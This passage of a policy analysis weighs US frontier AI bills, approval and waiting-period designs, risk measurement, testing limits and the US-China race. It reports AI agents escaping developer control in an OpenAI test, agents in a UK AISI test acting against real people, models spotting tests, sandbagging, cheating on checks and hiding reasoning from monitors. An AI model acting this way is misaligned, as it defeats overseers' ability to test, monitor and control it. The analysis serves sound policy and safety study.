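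The verifier's benchmark is also loose. The verifier has to assess whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each. Under a literal reading, a model with $100 billion in expected benefits would pass even if it had a 10% chance of causing a $500 billion catastrophe, because the expected harm is only $50 billion. The regulator could demand more through the minimum requirements for assessments, but Congress would do better to change the definition.

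Supporters want verifiers to compete. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI governance organization Fathom, argued in a statement published by Capitol Releases that a "competitive market of independent verifiers" would work better than trying to write perfect rules. Competition can improve tests, but it can also reward lenient verifiers, and there may be too few customers to support much competition. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) counts roughly five frontier labs and suggests that government assessments could be faster and more independent.

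Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* sensibly proposes that the government check models first, since no private market for this work exists yet, and gradually hand the work over if good private organizations emerge. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, Representative Josh Gottheimer also prefers government testers because he thinks outside organizations lack the security clearances and the capacity to replace them.

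### Approval before release

Approval and emergency blocking both let officials keep a model off the market, but they give opposite results when the evidence is unclear. If tests couldn't settle whether a model would help a novice make a dangerous virus, a developer under an approval system like the MONITOR Act's would have to wait until it could satisfy the regulator. Under the July FRONTIER Act, the developer could release the model unless the Secretary found an imminent catastrophic risk, and the Secretary would have to justify the order if the developer demanded a hearing. This difference may matter more than any number in the bills for dangers that are hard to measure.

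Lawmakers also have to decide what happens if the reviewers run out of time. In November, Gottheimer and Republican Mike Lawler introduced a narrower bill, the American AI Security Act. It would have the National Security Agency (NSA) review models for their ability to help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological and radiological weapons. The agency would have 30 days, extendable by 30 more. Developers would generally have to follow its recommendations before release, but could proceed if the government missed its deadline. This prevents endless reviews, but the models that are hardest to assess could be released before their reviews are finished.

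Developers update their models constantly, so an approval law also has to define what counts as a new model. The NSA would review a model again after a "substantial modification". Reviewers would spend most of their time on trivial changes if that included every minor update, but a developer could make an approved model much more dangerous through further training if it covered only models trained from scratch. The better test is whether the change materially increases the abilities that worried the reviewers.

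Requiring approval before public release would still not cover models that a company uses only internally. The SAFE draft covers these models by requiring tests before internal use, which is also the requirement most likely to slow development.

### Speed limits and the waiting period

The SAFE AI Act is the first bill to deal directly with recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build more capable successors, which then do the same. CAISI could require companies to "maintain specified levels of meaningful human oversight", which Hashim and colleagues think would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. It could also require companies to specify and keep to limits on how fast capabilities grow, or on the resources used to develop models. If companies propose the limits, CAISI will need the power to reject lax ones, or the result will resemble a safety framework under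 state law.

Limits on resources are easier to check. Wiblin writes in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI* that California officials have suggested one such limit, a cap on the computing power a company can devote to having AI systems do AI research. A fixed cap becomes less restrictive as algorithms improve. If the same research needs half as much computation each year, the cap allows four times as much research after two years, so the regulator would have to keep lowering it.

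Amodei's waiting period would instead require a developer to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop a more advanced one. How much this slows development depends on what the developer does in the meantime.

A hypothetical developer produces a much stronger model every 180 days. It spends the first 45 days testing each new model and doing safety work, then uses the model to help build its successor over the next 135 days. In this example, the previous model can do the same research at two-thirds of the speed.

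| What happens during the wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|
| The wait starts after testing, and research stops | 240 days between models, 25% fewer models a year | 270 days, 33% fewer |
| Testing and safety work count toward the wait | 195 days, 8% fewer | 225 days, 20% fewer |
| Research also continues with the previous model once testing ends | 185 days, 3% fewer | 195 days, 8% fewer |

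In the last case, a 90-day wait leaves 45 days after testing. The older model does 30 days' worth of research in that time, so the company loses 15 days. In general, if the normal interval is *T* days and the wait adds *d* days, the number of models a year falls by a fraction *d* / (*T* + *d*).

The same wait becomes much more restrictive if AI starts to speed up its own development. Suppose the normal interval between models shrinks from 180 days to 30. An idle 90-day wait would then stretch it to 120 days, cutting the pace of development by 75%. However fast research became, no chain of models could pass through more than about four such waits a year. The rule would therefore slow development most when it might otherwise escape human control, and have little effect while people still set the pace.

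Lawmakers would have to close a loophole. If the wait applies only after a large jump in ability, a company can avoid it by making a series of small improvements. Ten models that are each 5% better than the last add up to a 63% improvement. Regulators should compare each model with the last one that completed a full wait. They would also need access to a company's records, because AI writes much of the code at these companies and an engineer could easily use the new model before the wait ends.

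A waiting period gives outside evaluators a fixed time in which to work and limits how much a competitor can gain by skipping tests. It makes a model safer only if someone uses the time to find and fix problems. Anthropic has already delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, so a leading company, at least, can clearly survive a wait of this length.

Casar responded to Amodei's plan by calling for a ban, and the two disagree about more than timing. Amodei believes that companies can build superintelligence safely and that stopping would be impractical and undesirable. If he is wrong about safety, a speed limit would only postpone the disaster. But it would also give people more time to discover that he is wrong, so even those who want a ban have a good reason to support a speed limit.

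### State laws as a floor

The July FRONTIER Act would have stopped states from imposing new transparency, audit or incident-reporting duties on developers for catastrophic risks. Its sponsors were targeting the laws in California, New York and Illinois. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called an earlier draft of the act the best federal framework yet proposed, but thought its sweeping preemption would make it do more harm than good. Trahan's revision would override only state laws that are less protective than the federal one.

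The technology industry would prefer a single set of rules. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) cites CCIA's estimate that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Almost all of this is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, based on CCIA's own assumptions. The estimate also covers state AI laws in general, of which legislatures passed 131 in 2025 alone, so it is of little use for assessing three frontier safety laws that already share most of their definitions.

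A floor carries some risk of conflict if California later adopts standards that differ from federal ones, but it also lets California act first, which could be valuable if Congress is slow.

### Starting 18 months after enactment

Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect 18 months after it became law, or in July 2028 if the president signed it in January 2027. A company that produces a new generation of models every six months would produce three in that time. Wiblin thinks fully automated AI research might become possible as early as next summer and that limits on it have to be in place within three to nine months. That forecast could easily be wrong, but 18 months would be a long time even if progress continued at its present rate.

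The FRONTIER Act might take longer. Under the July text, the regulator has 180 days to write rules for licensing verifiers. It then has to license one, and developers have a year after that to hire it. The total is about 18 months plus the time it takes to license the first verifier.

Supporters can fairly reply that the SAFE draft would give the Secretary emergency halting powers almost immediately, and that good standards take time. The EU had to postpone its rules for high-risk systems because the standards weren't ready. But different duties need different amounts of preparation. Companies could start reporting incidents and admitting government evaluators within 90 days. They could also follow their existing safety frameworks, under threat of a fine, until federal standards replaced them. The AI Kill Switch Act gives the Department of Homeland Security only 90 days to write its rules,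 according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), though that bill covers much less.

### A regulator too small for its job

The Institute for Security and Technology argues that a check before release "binds in proportion to CAISI's capacity". For example, if six developers each submitted three models a year and CAISI had one team that needed 30 days per model, it could review only 12 of the 18. If developers had to wait for a decision, six models would be left over after a year, and the next one submitted would wait about six months for its review to begin. If models could be released once the deadline passed, the agency would never properly review a third of them. With a second team, it could review 24 models a year and avoid both problems.

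CAISI's budget is only $15 million. The June draft of the FRONTIER Act, called the Great American AI Act, would have authorized $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029 and put CAISI in charge of licensing verifiers, according to *GAAIA Discussion Draft Section by Section*, from Trahan's office. The House Science Committee also advanced a separate bill that would establish CAISI in law and authorize funding, as Roll Call reported in *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Even if a bill authorizes funding, Congress would still have to appropriate the money.

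The July FRONTIER Act doesn't mention CAISI. It gives the job to a new Under Secretary of Commerce. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* points out that the Commerce Secretary would appoint this person without Senate confirmation, unlike the department's other under secretaries. An administration that disliked the law could choose someone who would hardly enforce it.

This is probably the most serious practical objection to an approval system, but money could solve much of the problem. If each of six developers paid a yearly fee of $20 million, the agency would have $120 million, eight times CAISI's present budget. For companies that spend billions of dollars on a model, the fee would cost less than waiting a few weeks for approval. Congress could wait to make approval compulsory until the agency had enough staff, and rely on emergency powers in the meantime.

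### Thresholds too high to use

Critics worry that the government could almost never meet the conditions for blocking a model. Baker Botts observes that none of the incidents AI companies have disclosed caused $1 billion in damage or widespread deaths. The conditions in the FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft depend on a risk of that much harm, so officials could act before the harm occurred. But they would have to show that the danger was close, usually with a few warning signs as evidence.

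The Hugging Face attack would have been a hard case because the agents had escaped their developer's control but did little damage. The Secretary would have had to argue that a similar attack could soon cost more than $1 billion, citing forecasts like Amodei's. The company's lawyers would have replied that nothing had ever come close to causing that much damage.

Anthropic's draft bill would require the government to convince a judge before restricting a model. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) argues that the draft is much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release than it is now. The Fable case supports this argument, because in June the government restricted that model in three days without going to court. But officials never publicly justified the order, which shows why Anthropic wants a judge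 involved.

A better compromise is to let officials act for a short time before they have to prove their case. The July FRONTIER Act already does part of this with its 45-day preliminary orders. Congress could also lower the standard for those orders, so that officials could issue one if a model escaped containment or failed an agreed test. A mistaken 45-day suspension might cost a company hundreds of millions of dollars, but that is small compared with the catastrophes these bills aim to prevent.

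A bill's definitions can also prevent its powers from applying. The AI Kill Switch Act would fine companies up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order, but it covers only incidents outside "red-teaming or other structured testing" and only systems that a company offers to others. The attack on Hugging Face helped prompt the bill, but the bill might not have covered it, because the attack began during a test of a model that OpenAI had not released.

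### Large companies and new competitors

Any fixed cost of compliance is easier for a large company to bear. If a verification organization charged $20 million a year, the fee would be 0.6% of annual AI spending for a developer that just reaches the FRONTIER Act's top tier, and 0.04% for one that spends $50 billion. The fee would not keep many companies out of the market, because training a frontier model costs far more.

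Delay threatens new competitors more than established developers. An established developer can sell its older models during a 60-day review. A startup with one model and no revenue, spending $200 million a month, would lose $400 million before its first sale. The FDA's record suggests that reviewers can also work faster with companies whose methods they know.

The FRONTIER Act exempts small companies from its heavier duties. The second tier covers only developers that exceed both the revenue and the spending limits, so a startup could spend $5 billion on AI and still avoid it by earning less than $50 million. That is generous to new companies but leaves out some potentially dangerous ones. Anthropic's June framework, the basis for its draft bill, would cover a company that trains very large models and either earns more than $500 million a year from AI or spends over $1 billion a year on AI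 research. This rule is better because low revenue doesn't make a developer's models safer.

Some proposals would create much higher barriers. Representative Pramila Jayapal's framework would require an AI company worth $1 billion or more to get a charter from Congress, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026). Existing companies would need charters too, but they could lobby for them more easily than newcomers could. A regulator applying published tests would treat newcomers more fairly than Congress would.

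### Laws that outlast their methods

AI testing changes so quickly that a statute could require methods that are obsolete by the time it takes effect. King argues in *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best* that licensed verifiers solve this problem, because the law sets the outcomes they must achieve without prescribing technical standards. The July text supports his argument, since it requires the regulator to review the requirements for safety frameworks every year and to revoke a verifier's license if new technology makes its methods obsolete.

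The SAFE AI Act handles change by letting officials set the standards. Both approaches are more flexible than writing tests into law, but someone still has to notice when a test stops working. A verifier that has spent years developing a method will be reluctant to admit that the method no longer works, so the regulator needs its own experts to check.

The FRONTIER Act is less flexible about which models it covers. The regulator can raise the threshold of 10^26 operations but can't lower it. If the computation needed to reach the same ability falls by two-thirds each year, a model that takes 2 × 10^26 operations today would take about 2.2 × 10^25 in two years. The Act might then not cover an equally dangerous model. Congress should let the regulator move the threshold in both directions, or add individual models below it, as the European Commission already can.

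## Whether the safety of a frontier model can be measured against a standard

A law on frontier models needs one measurement to decide which models it covers and another to decide whether a covered model is safe enough. The measurement of coverage can be crude, because testing a harmless model wastes only a few weeks. The measurement of safety needs to be much more reliable, because approving a dangerous model could be disastrous, but it is currently much less reliable than the measurement of coverage.

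OpenAI's proposed standard uses perplexity and other evaluations to trigger further duties, and the ability to monitor a model as the main test of whether a developer has met those duties.

### Counting computation

Training computation is the easiest trigger to use. A developer can calculate it before training starts, and an inspector can check it against the number of chips and how long they ran. For example, 100,000 chips that can each perform 10^15 operations a second, working at 40% of capacity for 30 days (about 2.6 million seconds), perform this many operations:

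100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 2.6 × 10^6 = 1.04 × 10^26

That is just over the threshold in the American state laws.

But a model's abilities also depend on things this number leaves out. Better algorithms get more out of the same computation, which is how o1-mini outperformed larger models. Developers can also let a finished model use more computing power while it works on an answer, and Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) warn that this may make training thresholds less effective. If one company gives a model a minute to solve a problem and another gives the same model a day, the second has a more capable system with the same training total.

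### OpenAI's perplexity proposal

In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026), chief scientist Jakub Pachocki proposed a limit based on what training achieves instead of how much computation it uses. Developers would agree not to go below a certain perplexity until they had reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring their models.

A language model reads text one token at a time and assigns a probability to each possible next token. To calculate perplexity, testers give it text that it did not see in training and note the probability *p* that it had assigned to each token that actually came next. Over *N* tokens:

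perplexity = exp(−(1/*N*) × Σ ln *pᵢ*)

If a model gives the four tokens in a text probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4, the average of −ln *p* is 1.04, which is called the log-perplexity. The perplexity is e^1.04, or about 2.8, so the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing among 2.8 equally likely tokens. A lower score is better, and a perfect predictor would have a perplexity of 1.

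OpenAI published log-perplexities measured on its own internal code. The perplexities below assume that it used natural logarithms.

| Model | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | What it could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.69 | Hold a fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.48 | Reason productively in steps |
| A recent OpenAI model | 0.76 | 2.14 | Produce groundbreaking mathematics |
| Expected in future | 0.68–0.70 | 1.97–2.01 | Unknown |

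Perplexity has some advantages as a trigger. It reflects better algorithms as well as more computation, and it stays informative after models have mastered the usual tests. It also works the same way whether people or AI systems did the research.

Perplexity's biggest weakness as a measure is that it doesn't capture most of what developers do after pretraining. Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the score barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were released almost three years apart. In that time, models learned to work through long problems before answering. A limit set slightly beyond GPT-4's score would have missed most of that progress.

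Companies' scores are also hard to compare, because each company divides text into tokens in its own way. If two models predict a 100-byte passage equally well, with −ln *p* adding up to 20 for each, but one divides it into 25 tokens and the other into 20, their log-perplexities are 0.8 and 1.0. Dividing by bytes instead gives both 0.2. Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, has suggested a measure of this kind. Microsoft could already report a comparable score of 0.819 for its MAI-2 Base model, but only because it uses OpenAI's way of dividing text and had permission to use OpenAI's test data.

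Developers normally want to look as capable as possible, but a legal limit would also give those approaching it a reason to want a worse score. They could get one by leaving material resembling the test data out of training, or by stopping pretraining early and relying more on reinforcement learning. A regulator would therefore need several secret sets of test text.

A perplexity score also doesn't reveal which abilities a model has. OpenAI expects important new abilities to appear at a score of around 0.68–0.70 but doesn't know what they will be. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*, researchers at Google DeepMind objected that a low score does not prove accuracy, and Pachocki did not set a first limit or a date. The objection would be serious if a good score counted as proof of safety, but it matters less if the score only triggers a closer look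 at a model. The sensible approach is to set thresholds for computation, perplexity and tests of dangerous abilities, and examine any model that crosses one of them.

### Putting a number on risk

Some older industries set numerical limits on acceptable risk. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) gives the example of Britain's nuclear regulator, which treats a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year as unacceptable and one below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. AI companies mostly use capability thresholds instead, which are only a proxy for risk because the danger also depends on how many people want to misuse a model and how well their targets can defend themselves.

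Several research groups want to estimate the harm directly. In one method that Ziosi and colleagues describe, researchers choose a scenario, break it into steps, estimate each step without AI, and then use test results and other indicators to estimate how much a model changes it. Here is a simplified version for ransomware, in which criminals lock a company's files and demand payment:

| | Without the model | With the model |
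|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 100 | 100 |
| Attacks per group each year | 20 | 40 |
| Success rate | 5% | 10% |
| Average loss | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| Total yearly loss | $50 million | $200 million |

The model adds $150 million a year in losses, so if the law allowed $100 million, the developer would have to add safeguards. A 2025 framework by Siméon Campos and colleagues would make this easier to apply by pairing measures of risk with measures of safeguards. For example, once a model reached a given score on a hacking test, the developer's safeguards would have to reach a corresponding score.

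The result depends heavily on the inputs. If experts' estimates of the success rate with the model range from 6% to 20%, the added loss ranges from $70 million to $350 million, and the model could pass or fail. For ransomware, researchers can at least check their estimates against real attacks. *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency* (Karnofsky, 2024) noted that for AI-assisted weapons there were no past incidents to study and no statistics for estimating how often they would happen. Nuclear engineers also had very few meltdowns to learn from, but they could estimate the risk by multiplying the known failure rates of pumps and generators, which have no counterpart in a neural network.

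People who want to misuse a model also adapt to its defenses, which a pump does not do. If a safeguard fails on 1 attempt in 10,000, someone who makes 10,000 independent attempts has a 63% chance of getting through, and a person who learns from each failure will do better. Developers keep changing the system too, and a risk estimate made for a model no longer applies once they give it access to email or a company's servers.

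Many developers avoid absolute estimates by asking only how much risk a model adds to a baseline, such as a competitor's model or their own previous one. This is easier, but Ziosi and colleagues warn that the baseline can shift. If a rule allows each new model to be 20% riskier than the last, the risk can double after four models without anyone breaking the rule.

They also warn that a single score can suggest more precision than the evidence supports. That is a better reason to publish the range and assumptions along with the number than to avoid numbers altogether, because a company that calls a risk "moderate" has also made an estimate, and nobody can check it.

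### How much a clean test record proves

A regulator might try to avoid these estimates by testing a model until it is confident that the model is safe. If a model has a probability *p* of failing each test, its chance of passing *n* independent tests in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. When that chance is only 5%, a clean record lets testers rule out a failure rate of *p* or higher with 95% confidence. Solving (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 for a small *p* gives:

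*p* ≈ 3/*n*

If a model passes 300 tests without a failure, its failure rate is probably below 1%. Confirming a much lower rate takes far more tests. In the table, each test is assumed to cost $20 and take an hour, and testers are assumed to be able to run 10,000 at once.

| Failure rate to rule out | Clean tests needed | Cost | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | $6,000 | 1 hour |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | $600,000 | 3 hours |
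| 1 in 1 million | 3 million | $60 million | 13 days |
| 1 in 1 billion | 3 billion | $60 billion | 34 years |

A frontier developer could easily test for a failure rate of 1 in 10,000. But if its models carried out 10 million tasks a day, that rate would mean 1,000 failures a day. This might be acceptable for programming errors but not for attacks on other companies' computers. Testing for the one-in-a-billion standard used for aircraft is not feasible.

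Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA showed in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) that nobody could test software for long enough to demonstrate the reliability that aircraft need. To demonstrate a rate of one failure in a billion hours, a single copy of the software would have to run without failing for more than 300,000 years.

Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion the same year in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. They calculated that if testers have no other evidence, a system that has run for some period without failing has only about an even chance of running that long again without failing. By the same reasoning, a model that had passed 30,000 tests would have about a 0.3% chance of completing the next 10 million tasks without a failure. Aviation addresses this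 problem with evidence of careful development, but that approach is harder to apply to AI.

Using several safeguards would reduce the testing needed if they were known to fail independently. Showing that three safeguards each miss no more than 1% of failures takes only 900 tests, and together they should then miss no more than one in a million. But Butler and Finelli argued that proving independence would take about as much testing as proving the reliability of the whole system. In a 1986 experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, programmers separately wrote 27 versions of the same program, and the versions failed on the same inputs far more often than expected by chance. AI monitors may also fail together, since Bengio and colleagues cite evidence that separately developed models seem to process information in similar ways.

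Real use produces much more data than testing, but a model handling 10 million tasks a day would still need 300 days to reach 3 billion. By then the developer would probably have replaced it, and the count would start again. The record would also include only failures that somebody noticed, and even one catastrophe would be unacceptable.

### Tests that are losing their force

The calculation also assumes that a model behaves the same way during a test as it does afterward. Volkswagen's diesel cars behaved differently when tested, and Bengio and colleagues report that it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in the tests. A model that exploits a loophole may look more capable than it is. NIST, the US standards agency, says evaluators increasingly need to consider such loopholes. In some experiments, models have also performed worse than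 they could, which may make them look safer than they are.

Tests can also miss a problem when the model isn't doing anything unusual. In a study that Bengio and colleagues cite, models trained to sound warmer became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice. They scored about the same on standard tests as more reliable models.

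As models improve, capability tests become too easy to measure them precisely. In early 2026 METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 could complete programming tasks that would take a person 12 hours. But the plausible range ran from 5 to 66 hours, because the model had solved some of METR's hardest tasks, as Lee (2026) explains in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*. If a law had imposed further duties on models that reached 24 hours, nobody could have said whether it covered this one. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, had the same problem with its hacking tests. ITPro's *AI is getting better at security* reports that its longest task took experts 12 hours, which was too short to find the point where models became unreliable.

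Tests of honesty give inconsistent results. Two organizations recently measured how often AI agents cheat, for example by satisfying an automatic check without doing the task. The first column comes from the security company Gray Swan, as reported in Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*. The second comes from CheatBench, a test by the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, described in IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’*.

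| Model | Cheating rate, Gray Swan | Cheating rate, CheatBench |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% | 11% |
| xAI's Grok | 50.9% | 78% |
| Google's Gemini | 62.8% (Gemini 3.8 Flash) | 75% |

The tests may have covered different versions of Grok and Gemini. Both found that Claude cheats much less than those two, so they are probably measuring something real. But if a law allowed a cheating rate of 5%, Claude would pass on one test and fail on the other. Gray Swan also found that four OpenAI models cheated less than Claude, with GPT-6.2 Astra lowest at 0.8%, while CheatBench found that Claude cheated least, followed by Muse Spark 1.3 at 39%.

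Even the best score may not be good enough. According to TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, Gray Swan wants a cheating rate very close to zero because agents have many chances to cheat in a day's work. At 0.8%, an agent with 1,000 such chances would cheat about eight times.

If tests before release can't settle whether a model is safe, developers have to rely more on watching it in use, which is also getting harder. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) tracked the properties that let monitors catch a misbehaving model and found many weakening, some faster than UK AISI had expected. Monitors often read the reasoning a model writes out as it works. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that models increasingly solve hard problems without written reasoning and,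 when asked, can better control what their reasoning shows.

This supports OpenAI's choice of monitoring as the condition for passing the first limit, since developers risk losing this safeguard. For the same reason, the condition could become impossible to meet. Development beyond the limit would then stop until someone invented a better way to monitor models. A regulator might also be unable to tell whether a company had met the condition, because researchers poorly understand the limits of many monitoring techniques, as UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) acknowledges.

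### Rules that inspectors can check now

Regulators can impose requirements before they have a reliable measure of safety. Karnofsky thought that mature risk management for AI could take decades to develop, and that halting AI until then and leaving it unregulated were both unattractive options. He recommended starting with rough practices and revising them often, as software companies do with their products. He also suggested that critics focus less on a lack of rigor and more on whether companies revise their rules and resolve open questions.

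UK AISI recently had to do something similar. In August 2026 it disclosed that AI agents in one of its hacking tests had gone beyond their task and taken sustained action against real people. It paused its riskiest tests and decided what had to change before they could resume. UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) lists tighter controls on internet access, monitoring of tests as they run, and a reassessment of how the tests are designed. By October UK AISI could resume most of its work. It could tell that these changes were worth making without knowing the probability of another incident.

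A national standard could start with requirements like these:

| Area | Possible requirement | How an inspector could check | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security | Test computers can't reach the internet without approval | Hire experts to look for a way out | Whether a model could find a route they missed |
| Monitoring | Monitors catch at least 99% of staged violations | Stage 300 and see whether the monitors miss any | Whether real violations are harder to spot |
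| Staffing | Someone with authority to stop a model is always on duty | Call at 3 a.m. | Whether that person would recognize the danger |
| Incident response | The company can stop every copy of a model within five minutes | Order a drill and time it | Whether anyone would give the order soon enough |

These checks could have helped before the attack on Hugging Face. An outside team might have found the gap in OpenAI's isolation before the models did. Regular drills might also have shown OpenAI that it could not quickly trace an attack to its own agents.

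The main objection is that such rules certify effort rather than safety. A company could satisfy every row of the table and still build a model that no one can control. Bengio and colleagues found little evidence of how well current risk management practices work in the real world, and a study they cite found that companies had kept earlier voluntary commitments unevenly. Aircraft software rules also certify effort and have an excellent safety record, but regulators needed decades of flights to confirm that the rules worked, and there may not be time to learn the same way about frontier models.

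The objection is correct about what these checks prove, but the checks would still reduce some risks. A regulator could also add requirements for results as measurement improves. It could begin with a maximum miss rate for monitors and a maximum time to detect an incident, then limit the number of serious unauthorized actions per million tasks. Each limit should have a review date so that companies don't treat the first rules as permanent.

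A passed inspection could be dangerous if companies and officials treat it as permission to build ever more capable models. Good security and a quick shutdown procedure are reasons to trust a company with the models it already has, but they are much weaker reasons to let it train a model so capable that no one can tell whether it is under control.

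## Whether strict rules in one country would hand the lead to another

An American law can't hold back a developer in Beijing. Opponents of strict rules argue that if American companies wait six months for safety tests and Chinese companies don't, someone will build the same dangerous models anyway under a rival government, where American inspectors can't reach them. "Whoever wins AI, WINS!" Trump wrote in September, as quoted in Business Standard's *Trump backs unregulated AI to beat China* (2026). House Speaker Mike Johnson said that the country would lose its competitive edge under a moratorium, according to Qi (2026), in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*. NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* reports that White House adviser David Sacks saw the success of a Chinese model in July as proof that the United States must avoid excessive regulation.

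A 90-day wait just before AI starts to speed up AI research could decide which country reaches that point first. The Washington think tank CNAS (2026) warns that this point is approaching. The first developer to reach it might improve its models so quickly that nobody could catch up.

Whether strict American rules would hand China the lead depends on how far ahead American developers are, how much of that lead the rules would use up, and whether Chinese developers could keep advancing while American ones waited.

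### How far behind Chinese developers are

The leading Chinese models are mostly open-weight, meaning that anyone can download their trained parameters. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how long ago a publicly available closed model first matched each such model's score on a common index. On December 3 the leader, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind. It had been 64 days behind when Moonshot published it a month earlier, and the gap grows by a day every day until a better open model appears.

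The gap also varies by skill. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that an earlier model, Kimi K3, beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at building the visible parts of websites. It did much worse at hacking. In the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), it reached step 17 of a 32-step simulated attack on average, while the strongest American models reached step 28.5. It never ran code of its own choosing on a target in 41 attempts, while the American models did so in 20 of 41 on average.

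In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the gap in hacking ability between open-weight and frontier models at six to seven months. Earlier tests in UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found a gap of four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. The hacking gap is probably the more useful figure for national security, since a model can excel at tasks such as building websites without being dangerous.

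All these estimates compare released models. American developers often keep their best models internal for months, while Chinese companies tend to release theirs quickly. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* therefore adds two months to Epoch AI's average gap of seven months between the two countries, for a total of about nine months. The two-month adjustment is the writer's own judgment, and outsiders can't easily check it.

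### How much of the lead a delay would use up

The table compares several delays with Raschka's estimate and with a 200-day lead, roughly Epoch AI's figure for hacking. It assumes that Chinese developers lose no time.

| Delay | Left of a 93-day lead | Left of a 200-day lead |
|---|---|---|
| 19 days, as in the suspension of Fable 5 | 74 days | 181 days |
| 30 days, the longest review under the June order | 63 days | 170 days |
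| 60 days, the longest review under the American AI Security Act | 33 days | 140 days |
| 90 days, the longest waiting period Amodei proposes | 3 days | 110 days |

None of these delays would eliminate the lead, though the longest would nearly do so if the smaller estimate is correct. A six-month delay would eliminate the whole lead on the smaller estimate and most of it on the larger one.

If training continues during the reviews, these delays don't add up from one model to the next. The company and the government can also use a model while it is under review for public release, so the delay mostly reduces sales and leaves what the developer can do internally almost unchanged.

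Slowing development reduces a lead more than delaying release does, because the loss accumulates. Suppose a rule makes American companies produce 20% fewer models a year while Chinese companies keep their pace. The American lead would shrink by 2.4 months every year, so a seven-month lead would last about three years. Someone worried only about China should therefore prefer a delay before release to a limit on development, although the delay would not address the dangers of internal models.

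### How much Chinese progress depends on American models

Chinese developers would probably slow down too if American ones did, because they learn a great deal from American models. One method is distillation, which Toner (2026) defines as prompting a model to produce outputs that another developer can use as training data. Anthropic reported that three Chinese companies had used over 24,000 accounts for more than 16 million such exchanges with its models. Chinese developers can also copy published ideas and buy training data for less a few months after American companies do.

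ChinaTalk cites an estimate from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, of how much distillation helps Chinese companies. The top American companies have about 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese ones, which should by itself give them a 13-month lead. Distillation cuts that lead by about half, to six or seven months. The estimate relies on little direct evidence, because Chinese companies don't publish how much of their training data came from American models.

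Suppose American companies start holding each new model for three extra months before releasing it. If Chinese companies progress only by copying released models, their next models also arrive three months late. The gap between released models stays the same, and the gap with American internal models grows by three months. If Chinese companies progress entirely on their own, the released gap shrinks by three months and the internal gap doesn't change. They probably do some of both, so a release delay should shrink the American lead by less than the table suggests.

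A limit on computing power would shrink the United States' lead, but perhaps by less than people expect. If a 16-fold advantage in computing power, which is four doublings, gives a 13-month lead, each doubling adds a little over three months. If American companies gave up half their computing power, the lead would then fall from about six and a half months to about three.

*AI regulation could boost US security and slow China, analysis says* (2026) summarizes an analysis that compares the United States to a speedboat and China to the water skier it pulls, who has to slow down when the boat does. This exaggerates China's dependence, because a water skier can't overtake the boat. ChinaTalk's comparison to two cyclists is better, because the one riding close behind saves energy but can still pass if the leader slows down too much.

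American companies are also trying to stop the copying. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that its new defenses cut the amount of data distillers collect by 90–99%, although it expects attackers to find ways around them. If the defenses hold, the American lead should grow toward 13 months, which would leave more time for safety work. But Chinese developers would depend less on American releases, so a slowdown in the United States would slow China less.

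### Export controls as a way to buy time

Amodei wants the United States to slow down while keeping its limits on advanced chip sales to China. *2028*, an essay on competition between the two countries, estimates that tighter chip controls and less distillation together could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. A 90-day waiting period would use up an eighth to a quarter of that lead.

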